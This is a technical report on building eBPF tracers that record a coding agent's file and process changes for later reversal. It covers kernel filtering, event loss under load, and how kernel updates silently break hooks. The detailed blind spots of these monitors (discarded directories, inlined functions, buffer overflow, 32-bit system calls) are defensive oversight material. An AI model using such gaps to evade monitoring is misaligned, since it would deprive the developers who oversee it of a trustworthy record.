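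This didn't solve the problem on the machine. Some workloads made up to 5,000 relevant system calls a second, and a user-space process had to read and check an event for each one. In early benchmarks, the process fell behind on some machines and the buffer dropped events. Better filtering in user space couldn't prevent these losses, because events had to pass through the buffer first.

Datadog then moved part of the filtering into its eBPF programs. In its example, about 5,000 events a second occur in the kernel, about 300 reach user space, and fewer than one reaches the central servers. Datadog reports that filtering in the kernel removes up to 94% of events. These are the company's own figures, and the article doesn't specify which rules or workloads produced the 94%.

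Ghigoff and colleagues also say that no events were dropped with the filters in place. Fournier is more cautious in *Hardening eBPF for runtime security*, a later article from the same company. He puts the reduction under the default rules at up to 95%, but still describes how the software recovers when it misses a program launch. The software compares the inode of the running program with the one in its records and, if they differ, rereads the process's details from `/proc`.

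### How a rule becomes a kernel filter

Datadog's rules are conditions on the fields of an event. Fournier, Afchain and Baubeau (2021), in *Runtime Security with eBPF*, give this example:

```
open.file.path == "/etc/shadow" && open.flags & O_RDWR > 0
```

It matches when a program opens `/etc/shadow`, where Linux keeps its password hashes, for both reading and writing. The software turns such a rule into a filter as follows:

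1. It lists the types of event that the rules mention and attaches only the eBPF programs it needs.
2. It extracts values that make an event worth checking, in this case the filename `shadow` and the flag `O_RDWR`. Datadog calls these values approvers.
3. It stores the approvers in eBPF maps.
4. When a program opens a file, the eBPF program looks for a matching approver and discards the event if there is none.
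5. The user-space process checks the remaining events against the full rules.

The approver contains only the last part of the path, so opening `/home/dev/shop/shadow` can also send an event to user space, where the full rule rejects it. The kernel's check can let through unneeded events, but it should never discard an event that matches a rule.

Wildcards make approvers much less useful. If the rule covers `/etc/*` instead of `/etc/shadow`, there is no single filename to extract, so only the flag can serve as an approver. If the rule doesn't test the flags either, it has no approver. According to Datadog's *Guidelines for Writing Custom Workload Protection Rules*, one such rule disables approvers for that event type across the whole policy. For example, if an administrator with a hundred rules for named files adds one rule that matches every open in `/etc`, approvers no longer filter any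 opens.

### Learning which directories to ignore

The software has a second kind of filter for these cases, which Datadog calls a discarder. Suppose the only rule covers `/etc/*` and a web server opens a log file in `/var/log`. The first event reaches user space and doesn't match. The rule engine then checks whether any event from `/var/log` could match. None can, so the software stores the directory's inode number in a map, and the eBPF program discards later events from that directory.

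A discarder can become wrong. For example, if someone moves the directory `/tmp/new` to `/etc/new`, the directory keeps its inode number, but its files now match the rule. *Runtime Security Monitoring with eBPF* (Fournier, Afchain and Baubeau) describes several safeguards. Some discarders expire after a set time, and the software can remove others when a file is renamed or deleted. When someone unmounts a filesystem, the software immediately removes all the discarders for its files.

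The map has a fixed size and makes room for new entries by removing the least recently used ones. Fournier warns that the kernel sometimes removes entries from this type of map before it is full. Early removal does little harm to a discarder, because the next event from `/var/log` goes to user space and the software adds the directory again. But if a tracer kept an agent's process IDs in such a map, the kernel would discard every later event from a process whose entry had been removed. An ordinary hash map keeps its entries but accepts no new ones when it is full, so the tracer's developers have to make it large enough and have the tracer remove each process's ID when the process exits.

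### Before, inside or after the eBPF program

Datadog's kernel filters are part of its eBPF programs, so the kernel must run a program for every event, including those the filters discard. On Linux 6.0 and later, a tracer that needs only one container can avoid this by attaching an LSM program to that container's cgroup. Container software usually gives each container its own cgroup, so the kernel runs the program only for processes in that container.

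Kprobes, tracepoints and fentry programs can't attach to a cgroup in this way, so they run for every process. They can either look up the current cgroup's ID and compare it with the target cgroup's ID, or send all events to user space to be filtered there.

Houssel and colleagues measured all three approaches. They ran two copies of each container with the same workload and traced only one, so half of the events were irrelevant. The overheads were:

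| Program and place of filtering | Network | Files | Processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSM program, before it runs (attached to the cgroup) | 0.69% | 7.89% | 0.45% |
| LSM program, inside the program | 0.85% | 8.55% | 0.85% |
| LSM program, afterwards in user space | 1.65% | 9.55% | 1.66% |
| fentry program, inside the program | 0.81% | 8.43% | 0.57% |

Filtering before the program runs had the lowest overhead on every workload, lower even than fentry programs, which have the lowest overhead per hook but have to filter inside the program. On the process workload, filtering in user space had almost four times the overhead of cgroup attachment. The relative difference was much smaller on the file workload, because most of the overhead there came from recording the events the tracer was meant to record.

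The gaps would probably be wider on a shared build server. Half the events in this test were relevant, but an agent might produce only a small share of such a server's events.

For a record of an agent's changes, the load on the buffer matters more than a percentage point of processor time, because a heavier load makes event loss more likely. In this test, filtering in user space doubled the number of events the programs wrote. Filtering inside the program avoids that extra load almost as well as cgroup attachment does, since both write only the relevant events.

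### What a record for reversal can leave out

Like Falco, Datadog's software discards events that match no rule. Datadog describes these events in its documentation as "benign or low-risk activity", but they can include an agent's mistakes.

Suppose an agent runs a script to reformat 200 CSV files in `/home/dev/shop/data`, and a bug deletes half the rows in each. The rules cover only `/etc`. When the script opens the first file, the event reaches user space, where the rule engine finds that no file in `data` can match a rule. The engine adds the directory as a discarder, and the kernel discards the events for the other 199 files. The first event doesn't reach the central servers either. Datadog's software has worked as intended, but the developer has no record of which files to restore.

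A rule for every file in the project would keep these events, but it would disable approvers for opens unless it also tested the open flags. It would still miss changes outside the project, so it is better to follow the agent's processes wherever they write, as with Tetragon.

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar et al., 2026) describes a filter of this kind. The system keeps the agent's process IDs in an eBPF map. At startup, it adds the agent's main process and any descendants it finds in `/proc`. After that, one eBPF program adds each new child whose parent is in the map, and another removes processes as they exit. All the other eBPF programs first look up the current process in the map and return immediately if it isn't there.

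This covers each child from its first instruction, as well as children that were already running, which Tetragon's `followChildren` option misses. The kernel still runs the eBPF program and its lookup for every other process, so Kashyap and colleagues are not quite right that only the agent's processes incur overhead. Houssel and colleagues' figures for filtering inside the program suggest that this overhead is small.

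One agent also produces far less data than all of Datadog's servers. At 5 kilobytes per event, a session with 20,000 events would take up about 100 megabytes, which a developer can easily store. The tracer can reduce this further by leaving out reads, which normally change nothing that needs undoing. Discarding events by type is much safer than discarding them by path, as long as the tracer keeps every type of change.

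### Using the container as the filter

If the agent has its own container, the tracer can filter by the container's cgroup and doesn't need to track process lineage. The filter then includes every process in the container, even one that an outside service started. It also includes anything a developer does there, so it works best when only the agent uses the container.

Cgroups could also separate one command from another. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents that run with their tools inside containers. To control memory use, it proposes a hierarchy of cgroups that follows the agent's tool calls. If each call had its own cgroup, a tracer could record the cgroup's ID with each event, and a developer could undo one bad command's changes while keeping the rest of the session's. A filter that compared IDs would need to accept these nested cgroups as well as the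 container's main one.

Containers can also preserve some prior state. Many use an overlay filesystem, which puts changed files in a separate layer and leaves the originals in the container's image. If an agent in a container overwrites `/usr/bin/node`, the original is still in the image. The overlay doesn't protect a project directory mounted from the host, because changes there go directly to the host's files. Datadog's events can show whether a program came from the image or from the layer of changes, according to Fournier, Afchain and Baubeau.

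### Work that existing services do for the agent

Both kinds of filter miss changes that an agent causes through a service outside its process tree or container. The service has its own parent process and cgroup, and it was often running before the agent started.

For example, Gradle, a build tool for Java, keeps a background process running between builds to save time. If a developer's editor started that process in the morning and an agent runs `./gradlew clean build` in the afternoon, the command may hand the work to the existing process. A lineage filter would then record the short-lived `gradlew` command but none of the files that the background process deleted and created. Conversely, if the agent's command starts the background process and the developer uses it later, the filter would attribute the developer's build to the agent.

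Adding such a service to the filter helps in this case, though someone then has to separate the agent's builds from the developer's. It helps much less with a database. If an agent runs `psql -c "DELETE FROM orders"`, the PostgreSQL server makes the change, and its processes may write data for several clients to the same files. An event for one of those writes doesn't show which orders the agent deleted. To find out, the developer needs the database's logs or a backup.

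Cui and colleagues extend tracking beyond the process tree by marking files that the agent writes and any process that then reads them. This could connect the agent to a script that a scheduled job runs later. But their tracer doesn't yet follow pipes, Unix-domain sockets, shared memory or network connections, and commands such as `psql` and `docker` use sockets to reach their services.

A lineage filter can still record the connection itself, because the agent's own process opens it. If the record shows that `docker` connected to `/var/run/docker.sock`, the developer knows that the Docker service may have made further changes and can check its logs for the same time. This works only if the tracer records local connections, including those over Unix sockets.

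## Measurements of event loss under load

Even after filtering, a tracer's events pass through a fixed-size buffer, which a burst of activity can fill. How soon the buffer fills and how many events are then lost depend on its size in bytes (B), the size of one record (s), the rate at which the eBPF programs write records (p) and the rate at which the reader removes them (r).

### How long a buffer lasts

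The buffer holds B / s records. Whenever p is greater than r, the backlog grows by p − r records a second, so an empty buffer fills up after this many seconds:

```
B / (s × (p − r))
```

Once the buffer is full, a new record fits only after the reader removes an old one. If the eBPF programs try to write p records a second and only r fit, the tracer loses a fraction (p − r) / p of the records.

An 8 MiB buffer holds 32,768 records of 256 bytes each. Suppose a build produces 150,000 events a second and the reader handles 100,000. The backlog grows by 50,000 a second and fills the buffer in about 0.66 seconds. After that, the tracer loses one event in three until the build slows down.

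The loss over a whole burst therefore depends on how long it lasts:

| Length of burst | Events | Events lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 75,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 second | 150,000 | 17,232 | 11% |
| 10 seconds | 1,500,000 | 467,232 | 31% |
| 60 seconds | 9,000,000 | 2,967,232 | 33% |

Doubling the buffer would delay the first loss to 1.3 seconds, but the tracer would still lose a third of the events after that. Smaller records help more, because the buffer holds more of them and the reader can usually process them faster. If each CPU has its own buffer, the calculation applies to each buffer separately. Tetragon's default buffer of about 65 kilobytes per CPU would hold only 256 of these records and fill in 5 milliseconds at the same rates.

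In practice, the reader's speed varies. It is an ordinary process, so a build that keeps every core busy takes processor time away from it and can slow it down just when events come fastest.

### Loss and overhead in existing tools

In *eAudit* (2024), Sekar, Kimm and Aich measured how many events existing tools lost and built a tracer that avoided the problem. They chose benchmarks whose system calls they could count in advance, so they could compare each tool's log with the true total. These included postmark, which simulates a mail server working with many small files, and shbm, a shell script that runs `/bin/echo` repeatedly. They configured the tools to record most system calls that create, change or connect files and processes, including every read and write. Most of the tests ran on a desktop with a 12-core Intel i7-12700, 16 GB of memory and Linux 5.19 or 6.2.

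On the postmark benchmark, Tetragon and Tracee lost about 90% of the records, and sysdig, which shares Falco's capture libraries, lost about 60%. Losses were generally worse when the benchmark used more cores, and sysdig's worst loss on any benchmark was over 95%. Compiling the Linux kernel was much easier to record because a compiler spends most of its time computing and makes relatively few system calls. Sysdig lost almost nothing in that test, though Tetragon and Tracee still lost a significant share.

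The tools also used a lot of processor time, which the table gives as a percentage of the time the benchmark used. The auditd program writes the log for Linux's audit system.

| Tool | postmark | shbm |
|---|---|---|
| eAudit | 4% | 5% |
| sysdig | 65% | 57% |
| Tracee | 270% | 184% |
| Tetragon | 694% | 615% |
| auditd | 900% | 118% |

Tetragon used almost seven seconds of processor time for every second that postmark used. The tools that lost events would have used more processor time than measured if they had received every event.

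auditd avoided loss at the programs' expense. In an earlier test on a two-core laptop processor, it recorded everything but made shbm about five times slower and postmark about eight times slower. sysdig recorded everything in that test only after Sekar and colleagues had added pauses that made the benchmarks about three times slower. Someone who may need to undo an agent's work might well accept a slow build in exchange for a complete record. An eBPF tracer can't offer that choice, because, as Trail of Bits point out, an eBPF program cannot block the process that produces the events.

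These results are old, and they don't show how the tools would perform with a policy that keeps only one agent's events. Sekar and colleagues suggest that Tetragon's developers may not have meant it for continuous system call logging. Its event records are large, and each repeats the parent process, the command line and all the user IDs.

The sysdig result doesn't directly apply to Falco either. Sekar and colleagues ran sysdig with its kernel module because its eBPF version was slower, so an eBPF-based Falco of that period might have lost more events under the same load. But Falco doesn't collect `write` by default, and it has since stopped sending separate entry events for most system calls.

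### How eAudit kept every event

eAudit is also an eBPF tracer, attached to the tracepoints at the entry and exit of system calls. It lost no events in any of the benchmarks. In the most intense one, 12 cores did nothing but read and write, at about 17 million calls a second.

eAudit's records averaged 17 bytes on postmark, compared with 175 for sysdig and 850 for auditd. The event type takes one byte. Each record contains only the last three bytes of the time in nanoseconds, and eAudit writes the rest in a separate record about every 16 milliseconds. Small numbers, such as most file descriptors, take one byte. When Sekar and colleagues padded the records to about the size of sysdig's, eAudit began to lose events under the 12-core load.

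eAudit also writes to the shared ring buffer much less often. Each CPU collects records in a small cache of its own, which needs no lock, and then copies 100 of them to the ring buffer as one message. Without this step, eAudit lost up to 60% of events on 12 cores. Messages of 18 records were enough to prevent loss on every benchmark.

Waking the reader is expensive too, so eAudit does it only once every eight messages. On the 12-core machine, adding a message to the ring buffer took about 0.8 microseconds (q) and waking the reader about 2.9 (k). A tracer that did both for every system call would spend 3.7 microseconds on each, which limits it to a few hundred thousand calls a second. With n records in a message and one wake-up every w messages, the cost per call is:

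```
(q + k / w) / n
```

For n = 100 and w = 8, this comes to about 0.01 microseconds.

The disadvantage is that more events wait in memory. On a machine with N cores, up to n × (N + w) events can be waiting, or 2,000 with eAudit's settings on 12 cores. Sekar and colleagues chose w by minimising the product of the cost and the number of waiting events. The message size n cancels out, which leaves:

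```
(q + k / w) × (N + w)
```

This is smallest when w is the square root of N × k / q, or about 6.6 on the 12-core machine. Any value between 5 and 10 gives nearly the same result.

eAudit gives each type of system call a weight. When the total weight of the records in a CPU's cache reaches a threshold, eAudit sends them and wakes the reader immediately. One program launch reaches the threshold, as do eight deletions or renames. No event should wait longer than about 16 milliseconds. The design is meant to stop an attacker from erasing important events before they reach the disk, but it doesn't prevent overflow. It would also help if an agent crashed the machine, because the events still in memory would be mostly reads and writes.

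eAudit's complete record covers only the calls it collects. The published list of 80 includes `write`, `rename` and `unlink` but not `chown`, `sendfile` or `copy_file_range`, so eAudit, like Tracee, can miss the data that `cp` copies into a file. The list also omits io_uring.

### Larger buffers and faster readers

Enlarging a tracer's buffer requires no redesign, but it doesn't prevent event loss under a sustained load. In *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023) raised sysdig's buffers from 8 to 768 megabytes per core, which could total 24 gigabytes on a 32-core machine. When a test program produced 1.6 million events a second on each core for 30 seconds, sysdig still lost 88% of them. If each record took up 256 bytes, each buffer would fill in about two seconds with the reader stopped.

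A faster reader raises the load that a tracer can sustain. Machado, Gião and colleagues (2025), in *No Two Snowflakes Are Alike*, wrote the same tracer with five different eBPF libraries. Each version had a 256 KiB ring buffer and wrote 156-byte records. The workload made about 33 million reads in 78 seconds, or some 430,000 a second. These are the shares of events that each version captured:

| Library | Events captured |
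|---|---|
| libbpf (C) | 100% |
| Aya (Rust) | 98% |
| BCC (Python) | 47% |
| ebpf-go (Go) | 37% |
| bpftrace (scripting language) | 14% |

The buffer, record size and workload were the same each time, so the difference came mainly from how the libraries handled the events. When the workload wrote to the disk instead, it ran at about a quarter of the speed, and every version except the bpftrace one captured at least 94% of events. bpftrace is convenient for a quick script that records an agent's commands, but such a script needs testing with a large build before anyone relies on it.

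Machado and colleagues also tested a version that copied up to 4 KiB of the data from each read or write. The records grew to about 4,250 bytes, so the buffer held only about 60. Every library then lost more than 96% of events, and more than 99% on the faster workload.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to save files' contents through the same buffer as the events. Tracee captures written files in much this way, though with a different buffer and larger chunks. Under heavy load, the contents can crowd out the events that give the files' names. A snapshot of the project before each command preserves the old contents without using the tracer's buffer.

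### The 2026 benchmark

Houssel and colleagues tested a wider range of tools in 2026, using network, file and process workloads like those in their comparison of hooks. For each workload, they chose a type of event whose true count they knew, such as 50,000 process creations, and counted how many reached the log. They ran each research system with its default settings in a virtual machine running Fedora 35, an old Linux distribution that some of them require.

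eAudit again lost nothing. Its overhead was 5.9% on the network workload and 12% on the file workload. Four other systems, CamFlow, ProvBPF, ConProv and SPADE, lost 90–100% of events in most workloads. The exception was CamFlow on the process workload, where it lost none, though it lost 95–96% on the other two.

Those four systems build a graph that connects processes, files and other objects as events arrive. eAudit only writes a list of system calls with their arguments, which Houssel and colleagues give as one reason for its better result. The simpler output is not a serious drawback for undoing an agent's work, because nobody needs the graph until something goes wrong. A tracer can save compact events during the session and later match descriptors to paths and link commands to the agent.

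Houssel and colleagues also tested sysdig, Tracee, Tetragon and LTTng, another Linux tracer, and report "considerable log loss", which they attribute to the large number of system calls and other events the tools monitored. General-purpose tracers with broad settings therefore still lost events in 2026. This is much weaker evidence of loss under a Tetragon policy that records only one agent's deletions, renames and writes.

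### Compiling, installing packages and running tests

Coding agents put much less strain on a tracer than these benchmarks do. *AgentLens* (Hong, 2026) tested ten agent frameworks on 11 coding tasks and found that they spent between 47% and 78% of their time waiting for the model to reply, with short bursts of local work in between. The tracer's buffer reader can catch up during these waits. Reading 100,000 events a second, it would empty a full 8 MiB buffer in a third of a second, so a backlog from one command would rarely last until the next.

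Most of an agent's commands also finish quickly. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents' workloads, found that 70% of Claude's tool calls took less than a second. Hong measured a median of 2.9 milliseconds for `grep`. Even at the rates in the example above, an empty buffer would take 0.66 seconds to fill.

The number of programs an agent launches varies widely. In Hong's tests, the median was 3 launches per tool call for the CAMEL framework and 117 for MetaGPT. If each of those 117 programs produced 200 events, the total of about 23,000 would fit in an 8 MiB buffer even if the reader were stopped.

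The main risk of event loss comes from a few heavy commands. In the *TraceLab* data, 4.9% of Claude's tool calls lasted more than a minute, but they took up 92% of the total time. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) points out that one Bash call may only inspect a file while another builds a project or runs its tests. The number of commands in a session is therefore a poor guide to how much a tracer has to record.

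Compiling a large project most resembles the kernel build in Sekar and colleagues' study, which made 27 million system calls and for which eAudit's log was 605 megabytes. If 80% of the 150,000 events a second in the example were reads of source code and headers, leaving them out would reduce the rate to 30,000 a second, well below what the reader could handle. Losing an event for a compiled file also does little harm, because the developer can delete the build directory and compile again.

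Installing packages is closer to postmark, since the installer may create thousands of small files in a few seconds. The median `pip` command in Hong's tests took 4.2 seconds. At the example's rates, an 8 MiB buffer would lose 28% of the events in that time. A buffer of about 54 megabytes would hold the whole backlog, so a larger buffer can prevent loss when the burst is short. Many installations will produce events more slowly than in the example because `pip` also waits for downloads. But failed `pip` commands took almost as long as successful ones, so an agent that keeps retrying an installation can produce several bursts.

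`pip` normally keeps a list of the files in each package. If the tracer loses events during an installation, that list can fill in missing names, but it won't include files that a package's build script changed elsewhere.

Test suites vary most in how many events they produce. Tests of a single function may do little besides compute, whereas tests of a whole application can start servers, create databases and delete hundreds of temporary files. Suppose eight test processes run in parallel and a mistake in one cleanup step deletes `/home/dev/shop/uploads`. Events for temporary files may fill the buffer at the same moment, and the tracer would then have no record that the uploads were deleted.

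### What a count of lost events leaves out

A counter of lost events, such as Falco's or Tetragon's, shows that the record is incomplete but not which files are missing from it. If the counter rises by 312 during a session, all 312 lost events could concern temporary files, or one could be the deletion of `cache.db`.

A count of zero lost events doesn't prove that the record is complete, because an eBPF program can't count an event if it never runs for it. Trail of Bits warns that under heavy load the kernel may stop calling an eBPF program for some events.

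A tracer's developers can at least show where events are missing. If the eBPF program numbers the events on each CPU, including those it fails to send, a jump from 5,200 to 5,260 means that 59 are missing. The timestamps on either side show when the loss happened, and the agent's log may show that only `npm test` was running then. For data sent in several pieces, Trail of Bits similarly suggests that the tracer insert an error message where some of the data is missing.

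Developers can also give deletions, renames and truncations a separate buffer, so that ordinary writes can't fill it. Another option is to keep some of the record in the kernel. *uringscope* (2026) describes an io_uring tracer that would have to send at least two million events a second on a system doing a million disk operations a second. To avoid this, the tracer by default keeps totals in eBPF maps, and its user-space part reads them periodically or at the end.

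A tracer for agents could use a map in the same way to list the files that changed. A script that wrote to `scores.csv` a million times would need only one entry. The map wouldn't preserve the order of the writes, but it would still identify the file after the event buffer overflowed. The map would need enough room for every changed file and its own counter for entries that didn't fit.

If the tracer lost events, the operator can find every changed or missing file by comparing the project with a snapshot from before the session. To determine whether the agent or someone else made a change, the operator still needs the remaining events and the agent's log.

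Without a snapshot, the operator can search for files whose change time (ctime) is later than the start of the gap:

```
find /home/dev -newerct '2026-11-03 09:14:07'
```

The results will include files that changed after the gap, but the operator can remove those that the record already explains. Setting an end time for the search would miss files that changed during the gap and again after that end time, because ctime stores only the latest change.

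The search can't list deleted files. But deleting a file updates the ctime of its directory, so a directory in the results with no matching event is a good place to look. In a Git repository, `git status` lists the tracked files that are missing. For other files, the operator needs a backup or an earlier listing of the directory.

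## DepSurf: how kernel versions change what a tracer can see

A tracer can miss operations even when its buffer is almost empty, because eBPF programs attach to the kernel's internal functions and read its internal data structures, and kernel developers change both in every release. A tracer that recorded every deletion may record none after a routine system update.

In *Revealing the Unstable Foundations of eBPF-Based Kernel Extensions*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) used their tool, DepSurf, to analyse 25 Ubuntu kernels and check 53 real eBPF programs against 21 of them. For 44 of the 53 programs (83%), something the program relied on was missing or different in at least one kernel.

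### How DepSurf compares kernels and programs

Of the 25 kernels, 17 are versions for ordinary PCs, spanning eight years from Linux 4.4 to 6.8. The other eight are builds of Linux 5.4 for other processors, cloud providers and low-latency work. DepSurf reads each kernel's debugging information and symbol table and lists the functions, structures, tracepoints and system calls that an eBPF program could use. It then records what differs between kernels.

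DepSurf makes a similar list for each compiled eBPF program. The program's section names show which hooks it uses, and records the compiler left for the loader show which structure fields it reads. DepSurf then looks up each item in its kernel data. Processing a kernel takes about 104 seconds and checking a program takes less than one, so a team that runs agents could check its own tracer before a kernel update.

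Tracee was the only one of the three main tracers in the study. The other 52 programs came from BCC, a collection of small tracing tools. These are the results for Tracee:

| Tracee relies on | Total | Missing from at least one kernel | Changed in at least one kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 67 | 14 | 16 |
| Structures | 98 | 14 | – |
| Structure fields | 250 | 53 | 9 |
| Tracepoints | 13 | 3 | 4 |
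| System calls | 446 | 202 | – |

These numbers make Tracee look less reliable than it is. The kernels include Linux 4.4 and builds for PowerPC and RISC-V processors, none of which Tracee supports. DepSurf also counts a missing function even if the program has an alternative. For example, the BCC tool `biotop` can use either of two pairs of functions, but DepSurf lists both pairs as dependencies. The 83% is therefore the share of programs whose developers have differences to handle, not the share that fail. Many of the problems are still real. Zhong and colleagues matched most of the types of problem they found to bug reports from BCC's users.

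### Changes to functions, structures and tracepoints

Between consecutive long-term Ubuntu releases, about two years apart, kernel developers removed up to 10% of functions and changed the parameters or return type of up to 6%.

A changed parameter can make a tracer's record incomplete or wrong. Since Linux 4.15, the second argument of `do_unlinkat`, the function that deletes files, has pointed to a structure that leads to the filename; before that, it pointed to the filename itself. A kprobe written for the newer version still attaches to an older kernel, but it treats the first bytes of the filename as a memory address and finds nothing useful there. The record then shows that a process deleted something, but not which file. Kernel developers also replaced the six arguments of `vfs_rename` with a single structure, so a kprobe that looks for an inode number in the old first argument reads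 unrelated data.

A renamed function is easier to notice. After developers renamed `__do_page_cache_readahead` to `do_page_cache_ra`, the kernel returned an error to programs that tried to attach to the old name.

Structures change more often than functions, with up to 18% changing between long-term releases. For example, developers replaced the `state` field in `task_struct`, the structure that describes a process, with `__state`. A program that reads only the old field won't load on a newer kernel.

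Even tracepoints change, although kernel developers try to keep them stable. Between long-term releases, up to 5% disappeared and up to 16% changed. *The current state of eBPF portability* (Petruhin, 2022) gives the example of `tcp_retransmit_skb`, which fires when the machine resends network data. Linux 4.20 added the connection's state to the record, just before the port numbers. A program that expected the old layout would report the state as the source port. Petruhin's company, Coroot, handled this by compiling a separate program for each layout.

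### Functions that the compiler inlines

A compiler can speed up a program by inlining a short function, which means copying it into the code that calls it. If the compiler inlines every call, the function no longer exists separately and a kprobe can't attach to it. This was true of up to 36% of the functions in the kernels Zhong and colleagues studied.

Fixing a tool after such a change can take a long time. A small change during the development of Linux 5.16 made the compiler inline two functions that `biotop` used to time disk operations. A Fedora user reported the problem a year later. The developers tried a second pair of functions, but the compiler had inlined one of those too. They then added two tracepoints to the kernel, and a Fedora version with the fix was released two years after the original change.

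A tracer has a worse problem when the compiler inlines only some of the calls to a function. For example, `vfs_fsync` makes the kernel write a file's data to disk. The compiler inlines it into the code for the `fsync` system call, which is in the same source file, but code in other files still calls it normally. A kprobe on `vfs_fsync` attaches without an error but reports only the calls from other files, so it misses ordinary `fsync` calls. Between 9% and 11% of kernel functions have this problem, including 14 of the 67 that Tracee uses. If it affected a function that deletes files, the record would look normal but omit some deletions.

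The compiler can also make a specialised copy of a function, for example when one argument always has the same value. It drops that argument and adds a suffix such as `.constprop.0` to the name. A tracer that attaches to the new name must also account for the missing argument, and the kernel doesn't provide that information.

### Build options

Two kernels with the same version number can differ if they were built with different options. For example, Ubuntu had switched off `CONFIG_NUMA`, an option for machines whose memory is divided among processors, on 32-bit ARM and RISC-V. Without it, `__page_cache_alloc` becomes a short inline function, so BCC's `readahead` tool can't attach to it.

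Cloud providers also leave parts out of their kernels. Compared with the ordinary build of Linux 5.4, the Azure build lacked about 3,500 functions and 39 tracepoints, and the Amazon build lacked about 1,800 functions and 9 tracepoints. The Google build lacked 319 functions and no tracepoints. Much of what Amazon and Azure removed was device drivers that cloud machines don't need, so many of these differences matter little to a record of file changes.

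The processor also determines which system calls exist. The 64-bit ARM kernel lacks 44 of the calls available on x86 PCs, including `open` and `chmod`, because newer calls such as `openat` do the same work. A policy that hooks `chmod` by name can therefore work on a company's x86 servers but fail in a virtual machine on an ARM Mac.

### What BTF and CO-RE repair

When a C program reads a process's ID from `task_struct`, the compiler turns the field's name into a fixed distance from the start of the structure. That distance might be 2,400 bytes in one kernel and 2,464 in another, where developers have added fields before the ID. An eBPF program compiled for the first kernel would read the wrong bytes on the second.

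BTF, the BPF Type Format, describes the kernel's structures and functions. Most current distributions include it with the kernel, usually at `/sys/kernel/btf/vmlinux`. CO-RE ("compile once, run everywhere") uses BTF to correct these distances. The compiler records the name of each field the program reads. When the tracer starts, its loader finds those fields in the running kernel's BTF and adjusts the program to match.

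This works for fields that have moved but not for fields that have disappeared. The developer can write code that checks whether a field exists and reads another one if it doesn't, but has to know about the change to do so.

CO-RE also can't detect when a field's meaning changes. For example, kernel developers changed the unit of `utime`, which holds the processor time a program has used, from clock ticks to nanoseconds. CO-RE still finds the field in the newer kernel, but an eBPF program written for clock ticks reports the wrong time there.

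Another weakness of kprobes is that CO-RE can't correct them when a function's arguments change, because kprobes read the arguments from the processor's registers, which carry no type information. The kernel has the argument types for fentry programs, so it can reject some mistakes that would go unreported in a kprobe.

The differences described so far lead either to an error or to a record that is wrong without one:

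| Difference in the kernel | Effect on the tracer | Error? |
|---|---|---|
| A field moved | none, because CO-RE corrects it | no |
| A field is missing | the program doesn't load | yes |
| A function is missing or fully inlined | the hook doesn't attach | yes |
| The compiler inlined some calls to a function | the tracer misses those calls | no |
| A function's parameters changed | a kprobe reads the wrong data | usually no |
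| A value's meaning changed | the event contains a wrong value | no |
| Several functions share a name | the hook covers only one of them | only since Linux 6.6 |

### Datadog's experience with silent failures

An error helps only if the tracer reports it. If the tracer skips a failed hook and keeps running, as Tetragon can, the operator may not notice that the tracer no longer records renames.

Fournier describes how Datadog's developers deal with this in software that supports kernels back to Linux 4.15. They define a minimum set of eBPF programs, and the software does not start if any of them fails to load or attach. They also test every kernel version and distribution they claim to support. The software tests itself each time it starts and reports the results to Datadog, so customers can see what it covers on each machine.

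Datadog's developers also prefer to hook functions that the kernel exports to its modules, because the compiler can't remove these altogether. This reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, since the compiler still inlines the most important call to `vfs_fsync`, an exported function.

Some of the failures Fournier describes don't depend on the kernel version. When an administrator unloads and reloads a kernel module, such as a driver or a filesystem, the hooks on its functions disappear. Datadog's software detects this and reattaches the hooks.

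Tracers can also miss system calls from 32-bit programs. If an agent builds a program with `gcc -m32` and runs it on a 64-bit PC, the tracepoints for individual system calls don't fire. Fournier recommends the general tracepoints that cover all system calls, but the tracer then has to check whether each call came from a 32-bit or 64-bit program, because the two number their system calls differently. On PCs, system call 10 deletes a file in a 32-bit program and changes memory permissions in a 64-bit one. A tracer that ignored the difference would record the deletion as a change to memory permissions.

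### Minimum kernel versions

The main eBPF features need at least these versions of Linux, according to Houssel and colleagues and, for the ring buffer, Fournier:

| Feature | Minimum version |
|---|---|
| Kprobes | 4.1 |
| Tracepoints | 4.7 |
| fentry and fexit | 5.5 |
| LSM programs | 5.7 |
| BPF ring buffer | 5.8 |
| LSM programs attached to one cgroup | 6.0 |

Distributions sometimes add newer features to older kernels, so you can't tell from the version number alone whether a tracer will work. Even on a recent kernel, LSM programs run only if `bpf` appears in `/sys/kernel/security/lsm`, the list of active security modules. If it is missing, an LSM program can load and attach without an error, but the kernel never runs it. Kprobes on the `security_` functions still work in that case.

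Houssel and colleagues don't consider the Linux 6.0 requirement a serious obstacle. Among older kernels, only 5.10 and 5.15 still receive long-term support, which ends in December 2026. But Ubuntu sets its own support schedule, and its 22.04 release came with Linux 5.15, so some machines that run agents will probably keep that kernel for longer.

The three tracers have these requirements:

| Tracer | Kernel | Other requirements |
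|---|---|---|
| Falco, modern eBPF probe | usually 5.8 or later | BTF and the BPF ring buffer |
| Falco, kernel module | 3.10 or later | permission to load a module |
| Tracee | 5.4 or later, and some 4.18 kernels | BTF; an x86 or 64-bit ARM processor |
| Tetragon | 4.19 or later | BTF and a list of build options |

Falco's developers avoid giving a strict minimum kernel version for the modern probe because distributions may have backported the required features to older kernels. Aqua Security's *Prerequisites for running Tracee* lists several older distributions on which Tracee can work with BTF files from BTFHub, a collection for kernels that lack their own. It also warns that Aqua Security hasn't necessarily tested every feature on every listed system. Cilium's *FAQ* says that some Tetragon features don't work on older kernels and recommends the latest stable kernel.

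A kernel can also be too new for an installed tracer. The verifier changes between kernel releases and may reject a program that it used to accept. Falco 0.44 included fixes for the verifier in Linux 6.19 and later, and added support for Linux 7.0.

### Laptops and cloud containers

eBPF tracers need Linux, so on a Mac they have to run inside a Linux virtual machine. Docker Desktop provides one for its containers. Older versions lacked BTF, and Tetragon exited with an error that named the missing file. Cilium gives version 24.0.6, with Linux 6.4.16, as an example of one that is recent enough.

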